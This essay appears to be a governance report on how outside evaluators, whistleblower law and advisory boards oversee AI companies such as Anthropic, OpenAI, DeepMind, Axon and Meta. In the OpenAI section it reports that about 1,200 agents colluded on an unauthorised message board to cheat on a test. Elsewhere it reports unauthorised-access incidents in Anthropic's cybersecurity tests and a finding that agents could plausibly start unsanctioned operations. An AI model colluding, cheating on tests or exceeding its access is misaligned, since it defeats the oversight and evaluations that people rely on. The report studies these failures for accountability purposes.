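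In October, the nonprofit METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's Risk Report on misalignment in high-stakes settings. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as relatively lightweight in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. For a similar review in 2025, METR also had written answers to its questions, interviews with key employees and a draft critique by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing Team. The 2026 review is close to the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' four levels of assurance, at which an auditor mostly has to take the company's word.

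METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. METR based this mainly on the limits of the models' abilities, rather than on the safeguards or the training meant to align them. Jurkovic and colleagues called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk. The reason for the rating should matter to Anthropic's trustees at least as much as the rating itself, because models become more capable with each generation and a judgement based on their limits may not hold for the next one.

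Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report. After reading them, METR thought that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A trustee who had read only the public version would have had too favourable an impression of that monitoring. The trustees could have asked for the internal version, but until METR's review they had little reason to suspect that the missing examples mattered.

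Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it. It removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing the company's comments.

METR's position at Anthropic improved that same month. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff were getting almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). They also received company hardware and a place to work, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

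On 5 November METR published two reports that drew on extensive internal data. One was the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), about the danger that AI could take over AI research and speed it up dramatically. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

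The other was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still freely publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. In October METR had seen little but could publish all of it. By November it had seen far more, though readers had to take much of it on trust. This compromise makes sense for the public, since competitors read public reports, but less sense for the trustees, who are not competitors and have a right to request information.

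It is unknown whether the trustees have used that right. Even when they request an outside review, it is not clear that anyone has to send them the unredacted results. When they have not requested the review, they depend on Anthropic to pass on the findings or on METR to publish them.

An outside review can also produce evidence before the reviewers start work. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents of unauthorised access, which it had found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. In August, while assembling transcripts it had agreed to show METR, it noticed a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as in the first scan, and found no other case as severe.

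### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI let three outsiders investigate on its premises for a total of six days. Their report is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra are on METR's staff, and Greenblatt, of the safety organisation Redwood Research, was working with METR under contract. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* quotes their statement that they took no payment from OpenAI for the assessment.

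OpenAI had the right to redact the report, but Wijk and colleagues state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the cases they mark in the text. The findings were unflattering to OpenAI, as about 1,200 agents that it had meant to keep apart had used an unauthorised shared message board and worked together for days to cheat on a test.

OpenAI influenced the investigation mainly through the choice of questions. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the same title, explains that OpenAI set the period in scope as 7 to 13 July, and the investigation mostly kept to it. The warning signs of May and June and the first security response on 5 July came before that period. The investigators also studied the agents' behaviour rather than the managers'. Their report is good evidence of what the models did that week, but the SSC could not learn from it who in the company had known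 about the problem or why the warning had not gone further.

The SSC could read the published report like anyone else. But the outside investigation happened only because OpenAI had invited the investigators, and OpenAI had no known obligation to invite them back.

### The embedded assessors

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees. Altman had pledged something similar on 12 September, "employee-like access" for independent evaluators.

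Ten days later OpenAI published its priorities and principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, under one principle, the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings. Security researchers often accept such a delay because attackers can exploit an unrepaired flaw. The case for delay is weaker when the finding concerns a bad decision by management.

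OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes their tasks. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published its own terms.

| Assessor | Task | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
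| Goodfire | Examine the inside of models to help monitor and debug training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Check how well OpenAI's tests detect deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December |

These terms fall short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established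 standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

Apollo also cannot publish information from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo has no access to the logs, Apollo must leave the claim out of its report, although it may disclose that OpenAI declined. The rule has a reasonable purpose, since hearsay can be wrong. Sutskever's 2023 memo against Altman relied on accounts that he never checked with the people involved. But the rule also gives management some influence over whether Apollo can publish the evidence most likely to embarrass management.

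Of the agreements described here, Transluce's does the most to get evidence to an oversight body. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the SSC will receive the complete, unredacted findings. Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and the committee, and can raise concerns with the committee directly if necessary. The announcement does not specify whether the committee can then order OpenAI to open its files.

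The SSC will see more than the public does. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models. The model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in was also an internal prototype. If Transluce found a serious fault in an internal model, the SSC would be the only body outside management certain to hear about it, and outsiders could not tell whether the SSC had acted.

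Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and a temporary workspace. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for further access, and Transluce will report which ones OpenAI refused. OpenAI must also approve each member of the team and can screen them for conflicts of interest. The published terms do not specify who could end the pilot early. It will end after six weeks, and the two sides have agreed only that they intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027.

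Conflicts can arise on the company's side too. OpenAI has rules on disclosing conflicts and on cooling-off periods, which usually limit how soon people can move between an assessor and the company it assesses. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence, but an assessor that has discussed a sale with the company it assesses is in an awkward position. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's task looks more like contract work than outside assessment.

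The SSC's right to Transluce's unredacted findings comes from a short contract that OpenAI chose to sign. It is unclear whether the committee has the same right to findings from Apollo, Goodfire and METR. Its access would be more secure if its own charter guaranteed it every assessor's full report.

### Do evaluators soften their findings to keep their access?

All these evaluators need the companies' cooperation. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies give it access and free use of their models. An evaluator might tone down a harsh report because it might not be invited back.

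METR's published work gives little support to this suspicion. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, yet Anthropic gave METR more access in October. In June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve first. METR disclosed this condition at the top and still reported a record rate of cheating. OpenAI later chose METR as one of its embedded assessors.

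The newer assessors have been just as open about the limits on their work. Transluce wrote before its pilot began that its access was not comparable to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo considers its terms too narrow for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training".

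Outside evaluators can be frank about the limits of their work partly because their agreements permit it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain its conditions and limitations in public an essential part of the agreement. Without that right, readers would see only the conclusions and might assume that Apollo had examined everything it wanted to.

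But published reports are a biased sample, because a company with a veto can block a damaging review and nobody outside would know what it contained. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the danger that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without permission. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026*, an online summary, the companies could have withdrawn without the public finding out, but those that stayed could not veto the final report. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start such operations on a small scale, though not to make them hard to stop. All four companies stayed in until publication, but a fifth company with worse problems could have withdrawn without the public knowing.

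METR also agreed with Anthropic's overall rating in both of its reviews of the August risk report, and criticised only the reasoning and the evidence. Anthropic may have been right, or reviewers may find it easier to criticise an argument than to tell a company that its models are too dangerous. The public record is not enough to distinguish these explanations, because nobody knows the true level of risk.

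The stronger evidence of dependence is what the evaluators agree to examine. METR and Redwood worked within OpenAI's dates, and Apollo started a pilot under terms it considers inadequate. Nightingale's researchers think Apollo may be unable to reach a definite finding. If so, even a completely honest report from Apollo could leave the SSC not knowing whether the models are safe. Before reading the evaluators' answers, committee members should therefore ask which questions the company ruled out.

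### The letter from three dismissed researchers

Employees can sometimes answer questions that evaluators were not allowed to ask, but they are also easier to punish. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. A week later, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they told the SSC, the internal Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak.

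All three had done work closely related to what the SSC oversees. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Jasmine Wang helped lead the work on OpenAI's safety cases. Mikita Balesni, a founding member of Apollo, worked on alignment tests and on keeping models' reasoning open to inspection.

The letter does not give OpenAI's reasons for dismissing the researchers, but it answers several accusations circulating at the time. The researchers deny leaking information to the news site The Information about new models that would be harder to monitor. They believe their contact with outsiders stayed within the scope of their jobs. Korbak tried to follow rules that OpenAI was still writing during the investigation. Board members and senior executives knew that Balesni was discussing commitments between companies, and Balesni removed sensitive details before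 sharing documents.

Wang, by contrast, had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access, but it failed to do so. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and, by her account, reported it within minutes. The researchers also mention rumours about a shared board-level memo, which they say nobody at OpenAI ever raised with them.

This account comes from one side of an employment dispute, which has obvious reasons to describe its own conduct favourably. A company may also have good grounds to dismiss people who mishandle confidential information, even if they work on safety. The SSC is better placed than the public to check the account, because the foundation it belongs to has a right to reasonable access to OpenAI's employees. It is unclear whether the committee has looked into the case.

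Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR, or to give outside auditors much less access and a narrower scope. OpenAI kept METR, but the terms it announced in November fell well short of Altman's promise. Their letter had also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The new procedures are clearer in some respects, since employees can find out whether they are on the approved list, but the letter had also asked for open discussion.

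The SSC received this letter because three people decided to send it after losing their jobs, when they had much less to lose than their colleagues who still worked there.

### What SB 53 protects

Since April 2024, OpenAI employees in that position have been able to report concerns anonymously through a hotline, and OpenAI prohibits retaliation against them. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* covers AI safety as well as misconduct. But the compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams that handle reports of possible breaches of law or policy are all part of the company.

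Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has barred developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees who report dangers, and from using contracts to silence them. The act is one of the laws behind OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*.

The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An engineer in another department who notices the same danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which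 mainly protects reports of illegal conduct.

Protection under SB 53 also depends on whom the employee tells. The act covers reports to California's attorney general, federal authorities, someone with authority over the employee, and colleagues in covered jobs who can investigate or correct the problem. It does not list outside evaluators or journalists. Korbak, Wang and Balesni probably held jobs that the act covers, but it might not help them on the facts in their letter, which mostly defends their contact with outsiders and does not describe a dismissal in response to a protected report.

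If an employee shows in court that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons.

The act also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for these concerns and to send monthly updates to anyone who reports one. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, excluding any whom a report accuses of wrongdoing. Directors must therefore receive this evidence even if management would rather withhold it.

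At OpenAI, the SSC members who also sit on the company's board should get these reports directly. Kolter should too, because the company must send him whatever its directors regularly receive. Anthropic's trustees are not directors, so the act does not entitle them to the reports. They would have to request them from the company or hear about them from the directors they elected.

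## Advisory councils at Google, DeepMind and Axon

California's SB 53 entitles a developer's directors to see what employees report about dangerous AI. Members of an external advisory council have no such right, and they usually have no votes or shares either. If the company ignores their advice, they can tell the public or resign. Three councils show how much these steps can achieve: a review panel at DeepMind's health unit, a Google council that never met, and an ethics board at Axon, the US company that makes Tasers and police body cameras.

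### DeepMind Health's review panel

DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought in 2014, founded DeepMind Health in February 2016 to work with hospitals in the National Health Service (NHS), Britain's public health system. The unit's main product was Streams, an app that alerted doctors and nurses when blood tests suggested a patient had a kidney injury. Streams did not use AI at the time, but the unit was also training models to read eye scans and help plan radiotherapy. DeepMind knew that many people would object to a Google company handling medical records, so it announced an Independent Review Panel along with the new unit.

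Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders, picked the nine members. They included Richard Horton, the editor of The Lancet; the venture capitalist Eileen Burbidge; and Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, whom the others elected as chair. None had worked with Suleyman before. He wanted people who could be angry and critical.

The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) described its terms in its first annual report. Members worked without pay and agreed to a simple pledge instead of a non-disclosure agreement. They could speak to the press whenever they liked, and their only obligation was to publish a report each year. DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year for a secretariat and outside experts, whom they could hire without the company's approval. They spent £59,315 in the first year, and DeepMind agreed to increase the budget.

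The members knew they could not judge the security of Streams themselves, so they hired a specialist company, First Base Technologies. Its analysts spent two weeks examining the app, its links to other software, the data centre and the way DeepMind's engineers worked. They found 11 vulnerabilities, ten of low severity and one of medium, and the panel published their reports. Another consultancy noticed that clinicians could not use the app's screen while wearing surgical gloves. Huppert recalled in *A New model for oversight of technology companies?* that he had asked Microsoft's health business whether it would consider a similar public audit. It replied that it didn't need one because it already knew its software was secure.

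Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren't clear how it uses health data* reported that the members did not seem entirely sure how the company applied AI to medical records, even though they had special access to systems and staff.

### What the panel's reports changed

The panel's most difficult subject was a data transfer that predated it. In October and November 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital group, sent DeepMind identifiable records on 1.6 million patients so that the company could test Streams. An article in New Scientist criticised the arrangement in April 2016, and that November DeepMind and the hospital replaced their agreement with a stricter one. The panel raised concerns about the original agreement in July 2017, after the two sides had corrected it. Journalists exposed the problem before the panel did, but the panel was only two months old when the article appeared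 and could hardly have acted first.

The panel commissioned a legal opinion from a lawyer at the firm Mills & Reeve on whether DeepMind had broken the law in the transfer, and gave the lawyer the unredacted contracts. The lawyer concluded that DeepMind had only processed the data on the Royal Free's behalf, which left the main legal responsibility with the hospital. That month the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, took the same view of the two roles and ruled that the hospital had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act.

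The regulator's agreement is good evidence that the panel had not simply bought a favourable opinion. But the panel had no role in reviewing the hospital, which turned out to be at fault, and had not discussed the transfer with it, so it could not comment on the hospital's conduct.

By June 2018 DeepMind Health had acted on much of the first report. It had addressed, or planned to address, the security weaknesses, hired an experienced manager for data governance, and published more of its hospital contracts. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) found the most radical change in the unit's work with the public, which included interviews, workshops and an online group of more than 50 patients and carers. The panel can claim only part of the credit, because the company had started working with patients in 2016 and was also under pressure from the press and the regulator.

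In 2017 the panel complained that DeepMind did too little to explain its links with Google, and a year later it found the explanation just as "conspicuous by its absence". DeepMind Health had also not decided how it would make money. The panel warned that people would suspect a hidden agenda unless the unit published its plans.

DeepMind Health could repair an app or hire a manager on its own authority, but its business model and its relationship with Google depended partly on decisions by the parent company, Alphabet. The panel had no agreement with Alphabet.

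The panel also wrote 12 principles for companies that work with health data, covering matters such as privacy, reasonable profits and letting staff raise concerns without fear. DeepMind Health agreed that the panel would judge it against them every year, but it submitted only one self-assessment, which appeared in the panel's final report in 2018.

### How the panel ended

In the same report, the panel asked whether Alphabet could order DeepMind Health to do something it had promised not to do, and whether a new chief executive could undo commitments that went beyond what the law required. The panel recommended that DeepMind Health find ways to make such promises survive a change of leadership or a decision by its owners.

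By then the panel had accepted terms that made it somewhat more dependent on DeepMind. DeepMind's head of applied AI would have the final say on new members. The panel would give the company at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside its annual review. Members would receive £6,157 a year, which the panel had proposed because unpaid work suited only people whose employers could donate their time.

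Each change had reasonable grounds. Advance notice, for example, lets a company respond to mistakes before they appear in newspapers. But DeepMind's panel could only help nominate its successors, whereas Anthropic's trustees elect theirs.

*Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) announced in November 2018 that the Streams team would join Google, which could bring the app to many more patients. Research Professional News reported that the move would also end the panel. The panel was itself one of the promises that an owner could undo, a risk it had warned about five months earlier.

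Huppert attributes the panel's end to the reorganisation. Flipboard's *Google Quietly Disbanded Another AI Review Board Following Disagreements*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal story, also reports disagreements about the panel's effectiveness. Both may have contributed, since Google could have kept the panel after the move. After the transfer, Medical Device Network reported that Google had announced no plans for a similar panel or for publishing its NHS contracts. According to Huppert, neither Google Health nor the rest of DeepMind adopted an equivalent, although some improvements the panel had prompted survived.

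Huppert also found a disadvantage in the panel's freedom to publish. DeepMind Health could tell the members anything about its own work, but they could not learn about matters at Alphabet that required a non-disclosure agreement, which may well have included plans to reorganise the group. METR accepted the opposite arrangement at Anthropic in 2026, when it saw far more internal evidence but let the company redact much of it. An advisory body could combine access with the freedom to publish by having a few members sign secrecy agreements while keeping the right to publish their conclusions.

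### Google's council of 2019

Four months after the announcement about Streams, Google set up an advisory body for the whole company, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs and chief legal officer, introduced it on 26 March 2019 in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019). The council was to consider the hardest questions raised by the company's AI principles, such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. Its eight members were to meet four times that year, starting in April, and Google planned to publish a summary of their discussions.

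According to MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an AI council to head off controversy* (2019), Walker said the council would review the company's projects and plans. In *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* (2019), Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher and one of the council's eight members, wrote that she had expected to spend a full day on a proposed face recognition policy. She put this at a quarter or more of the time Google wanted from members, which implies a total of about four days at most. Experts can find weaknesses in a written policy in a day, but four days is too little time to inspect the projects of one of the world's largest technology companies.

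The dispute over membership began almost at once. Google employees objected to statements about transgender people by one member, Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. They started a petition for her removal, arguing that the appointment "elevates and endorses her views", Business Insider reported. Nearly 2,500 employees signed it, according to The Week's *Why Google has dropped its AI ethics board*. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, withdrew from the council, saying it was not the right forum for him.

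Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before its first meeting. The company said in a statement quoted by Time that the council could not function as intended "in the current environment". It promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions.

Bryson thought the critics had misunderstood the purpose of the council, which was never meant to control Google. Bryson believed the company had deliberately chosen outspoken people who disagreed with one another so that they would find faults its own staff had missed. After the council was dissolved, Google presumably still had its policy on face recognition, but without the outside criticism. Bryson argued that this left everyone less safe, including the groups the petitioners wanted to defend.

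The petitioners also had a point, because employees could reasonably care who got a seat. Google had given the council no powers, so a seat was mainly a mark of respect from the company. Bryson's argument would have been more persuasive if Google had explained in advance how it chose the members and what it would do with their advice, instead of giving the public only a list of names.

Google could have removed James or defended her appointment, but it ended the whole council. The council's members had no say in this, and they had nothing to publish because they had not yet seen anything. Only Google's employees put real pressure on the company. Unlike OpenAI's staff in 2023, they did not have to threaten to leave.

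### Councils inside Google DeepMind

Google had already agreed to create an ethics board when it bought DeepMind in 2014, but it did not disclose the members. DeepMind's founders later spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, similar to a nonprofit's, so that no single company would control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks.

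Google DeepMind, which Google formed in 2023 by merging DeepMind with another of its research groups, relies on internal councils. Its Responsibility and Safety Council reviews safety tests of Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. In 2025 Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, a senior manager, co-chaired it. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, led a separate AGI Safety Council. According to the company's 2025 safety framework, such councils would approve its plan for dealing with a model that came close to a dangerous level of ability.

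Members of these councils can learn about a model months before outsiders do, and they work with the people who would have to delay it. But they are Google employees, and Google can replace them or change their remit. In a 2024 report on Gemini, Google wrote that the Responsibility and Safety Council "informs" release decisions, which leaves open whether the council can block a release or only comment on it. Google has published little about how the councils reach decisions, and outsiders cannot tell how often the councils have asked for a delay.

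### Axon's board and face recognition

Axon's AI Ethics Board lasted longer than either of Google's external bodies. Axon announced it in April 2018 to give expert guidance on the company's AI products, especially their effects on communities (Axon, 2018). The board met twice a year, and its members came from universities, digital rights groups and law enforcement. MuckRock's *Shifting from Tasers to AI, Axon wants to use terabytes of data* reported that one member, Jeremy Gillula, described the board's role as purely advisory.

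The board's best-known success came in 2019, when it concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use in police body cameras. The company pledged that June to follow the recommendation, according to Biometric Update's *Axon increases AI Ethics Board diversity with three new members*. The decision affected far more people than most advice from a voluntary board, because Axon is the dominant supplier of body cameras in the United States.

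The board had some advantages in this case. Studies had found that face recognition made more errors with some groups than with others, and civil liberties organisations opposed it, so rejecting the board's advice would have exposed Axon to wide criticism. The board could still point to other results. Axon withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media and supported legislation to control licence plate readers, although it sometimes rejected the board's advice.

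### The drone vote and the resignations

According to Fortune (2022), Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, had wanted to put drones with stun weapons in schools since at least 2019, when he described the idea in a book. Axon took a much narrower proposal to its board, in which police would try out a Taser-equipped drone only where it might spare an officer from using a gun.

The board studied the project for more than a year. In the spring of 2022 it voted eight to four to recommend against the trial. Its members knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also described the controls a responsible trial would need. They had just started writing a public report on the proposal and their deliberations.

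On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced that it would develop Taser-equipped drones and station them in schools and other public places, where surveillance cameras would stream live video. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reported that the board had never considered drones as a defence against mass shootings. The board had also warned Axon for years against constant live surveillance.

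Some members learned of the announcement beforehand and pleaded with the company to hold back. Nine members resigned four days after the announcement. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they accused Axon of breaking its commitment to consult them and wrote that they had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner". They stressed that they had always accepted their advisory role. They were leaving because Axon had announced, without asking them, a far more ambitious plan than the one they had just voted against.

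In an interview with the Associated Press the week before, Smith had defended the idea as a way to save lives. But Axon halted the project as the members resigned, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. The resignations were probably not the only reason, because the announcement had also alarmed many people outside the company. Still, they let journalists report that most of Axon's own advisers opposed the plan, which is harder for a company to dismiss than outside criticism.

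Axon continued to invest in drones after it dropped its controversial plan for schools. The Markup reported in 2023 that the company had since bought a maker of military drones, though this does not mean that it revived the school plan.

### Axon's new council and the Edmonton trial

Axon replaced the board later in 2022 with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. Its members are academics, community leaders and advocates of restorative justice from the United States and Britain. Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation* says they advise on a limited number of early-stage products each year. Early advice is useful because the design is still easy to change. But if Axon chooses which products the council sees, it can leave out the ones most likely to cause an argument.

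Axon returned to face recognition in December 2025, when police in Edmonton, Canada, announced a limited trial on body cameras in partnership with the company (Edmonton Police Service, *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition*, 2025). The cameras looked for 6,341 people whom the police had flagged as potentially dangerous and another 724 with serious criminal warrants. About 50 officers took part, according to the Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*, an Associated Press report. The officers did not learn of any matches while on patrol, and staff analysed the results later at the station.

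Smith called the trial "early-stage field research" rather than a product launch. He argued that the technology had become much more accurate since 2019 and that tests in real conditions would show which safeguards it needed. His argument is a fair reason to revisit the board's advice, which was based largely on the technology's poor reliability. But Axon acknowledged that distance, lighting and angle could still make the technology less accurate for people with darker skin.

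Barry Friedman, a New York University law professor who had chaired the old board, objected mainly to how Axon went about it. He did not oppose a trial in principle, but he wanted Axon to publish its evaluations, and he wanted legislators and independent scientists involved before police used the technology. The Edmonton police sent their privacy assessment to Alberta's privacy commissioner the day they announced the trial, so the commissioner had no time to review it first. It is not clear whether Axon consulted its new council.

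Commercial pressure alone does not explain Axon's change of course. Its closest competitor, Motorola Solutions, told the Associated Press that it could also add face recognition to body cameras but had chosen not to use it for "proactive identification". Motorola's policy is voluntary, as Axon's 2019 pledge was, and the company did not rule out changing it.

In October 2026, Axon announced a new body camera with 25 times the AI processing power of earlier generations (Axon, 2026). The extra power is meant to help officers during a call, for example by capturing the details of a driving licence. It makes the company's choice of software more important, though it does not settle whether Axon will offer face recognition more widely.

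### What members can achieve by publishing or resigning

Publication worked best at DeepMind Health when the panel made a specific request and could check a year later whether the company had met it. But publication is slow. Axon's advisory board members had barely begun their report when Smith announced the school drones, and few people outside the company could have known about the vote.

A rule making every vote public within, say, two weeks would have helped them. Police chiefs and investors might then have heard the board's objections before Smith's announcement instead of after it. But Axon might have brought fewer unfinished ideas to a board that would soon publish its opinion of them.

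Resigning is quicker, and it has more effect when many members leave together. Acquisti resigned from Google's council by himself with a mild explanation, and Google dissolved the council only after the petition had grown. Nine members of Axon's board resigned on the same day and issued a joint statement explaining exactly what the company had done.

But members can resign only once. When Axon tested face recognition in 2025, Friedman had to ask for its evaluations through the press. If he and his colleagues had still been on the board, they might have seen the results and argued against the trial before it began. But if they had stayed, Axon could have kept using their reputations after ignoring them on the drone. Resigning therefore makes most sense when the decision at stake matters more than anything the members could expect to influence later, which they have to judge without knowing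 what the company will do next.

A threat to resign might achieve more than a resignation, since a company that gives in keeps its advisers. The threat works only if managers care about losing them. Axon's advisers pleaded unsuccessfully with the company before the announcement, so either the company did not expect so many to leave or it thought the drone was worth the loss.

### The case for advice without power

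Advisory bodies appeal to companies, and sometimes to their own members, partly because they are weak. Managers have less reason to hide a half-formed plan from people who cannot veto it. Former members of Axon's advisory board wrote that it had given them an "unparalleled view" of what suppliers of police technology were thinking of making. They valued this because they could pass on what they learned to the public and to legislators. A regulator might not have heard about the same products until they were on sale. But companies choose how much to tell an advisory board, and Smith was not as open about the plan for schools.

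Speed is another advantage. A company can appoint a panel in weeks, while a new law can take years. DeepMind's panel started at the same time as the unit it reviewed. According to Huppert, the Information Commissioner took more than a year to investigate a single data transfer. In that time, the panel commissioned its own legal advice and security tests. But the regulator's ruling obliged the hospital to act, while DeepMind was free to ignore the panel.

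An advisory body can also bring together knowledge that neither a company nor a regulator has. DeepMind's panel asked Britain's medical royal colleges to suggest specialists in kidney disease, eye care and cancer treatment. These specialists pointed out how hard it would be to introduce the new tools in busy hospitals. Google's council would have included a philosopher, a former diplomat and a mathematician. Few companies employ people with such varied backgrounds, and even fewer would encourage them to spend a whole day criticising a policy.

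Critics reply that companies use such bodies for "ethics washing", which means displaying well-known advisers to look responsible without accepting real limits. Huppert agrees that this often happens and found that it damaged his own panel. Journalists were so used to sanitised reports that they sometimes treated the panel's modest criticisms as hints of something much worse. He supports stronger legislation but argues that laws can only set a minimum, and that advisers can push a company to exceed it.

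This is a sensible role for an advisory body, as long as nobody relies on it to stop a dangerous product. The body would be more secure if the company had to respond publicly to its recommendations and could not abolish it at short notice. DeepMind's panel had neither the money nor the legal standing to survive a reorganisation. Meta, by contrast, funds its Oversight Board through a separate trust and has agreed to follow the board's rulings on individual posts.

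## Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has firmer guarantees of funding and tenure than the advisory councils at Google, DeepMind and Axon had. Its cases concern whether Meta was right to remove or leave up content on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Automated systems make many of those decisions, so the board oversees one way in which Meta uses AI, but it does not oversee how Meta builds AI or review the safety of frontier models.

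### The trust and its money

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, created a trust for the Oversight Board in October 2019 and promised it $130 million. In July 2022 the board announced that Meta would add $150 million. The trust owns a separate company that pays the board's members and employs its staff, so none of them work for Meta.

The trust is irrevocable. Under the current trust agreement (Oversight Board, 2026), Meta can exchange the trust's assets for others of equal value but cannot take value out. If the trustees decide that the trust can no longer fulfil its purpose, the remaining money goes to organisations that protect free expression, so Meta would recover nothing by closing the board.

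Apart from some insurance costs, Meta does not have to put more money into the trust. The trustees can recommend a further payment, but Meta may refuse it "in its sole and absolute discretion".

Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had told board members it might stop paying after 2028. The company had already cut the board's funding significantly for 2026 and signalled further cuts for the next two years, and staff expected another round of layoffs. In May 2026 Paolo Carozza, a co-chair of the board, announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta had agreed to secure the board's work through 2028.

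Carozza gave no amount, but MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* cites a Reuters figure of $13 million. The 2022 contribution was more than 11 times as large, though the two are not directly comparable because the new money adds to whatever the trust still holds. The trust agreement allows for six individual trustees, a chair paid $220,000 a year and five others paid $200,000 each, before adjustment for inflation. Their pay alone would total $3.66 million over three years, or 28% of the new money.

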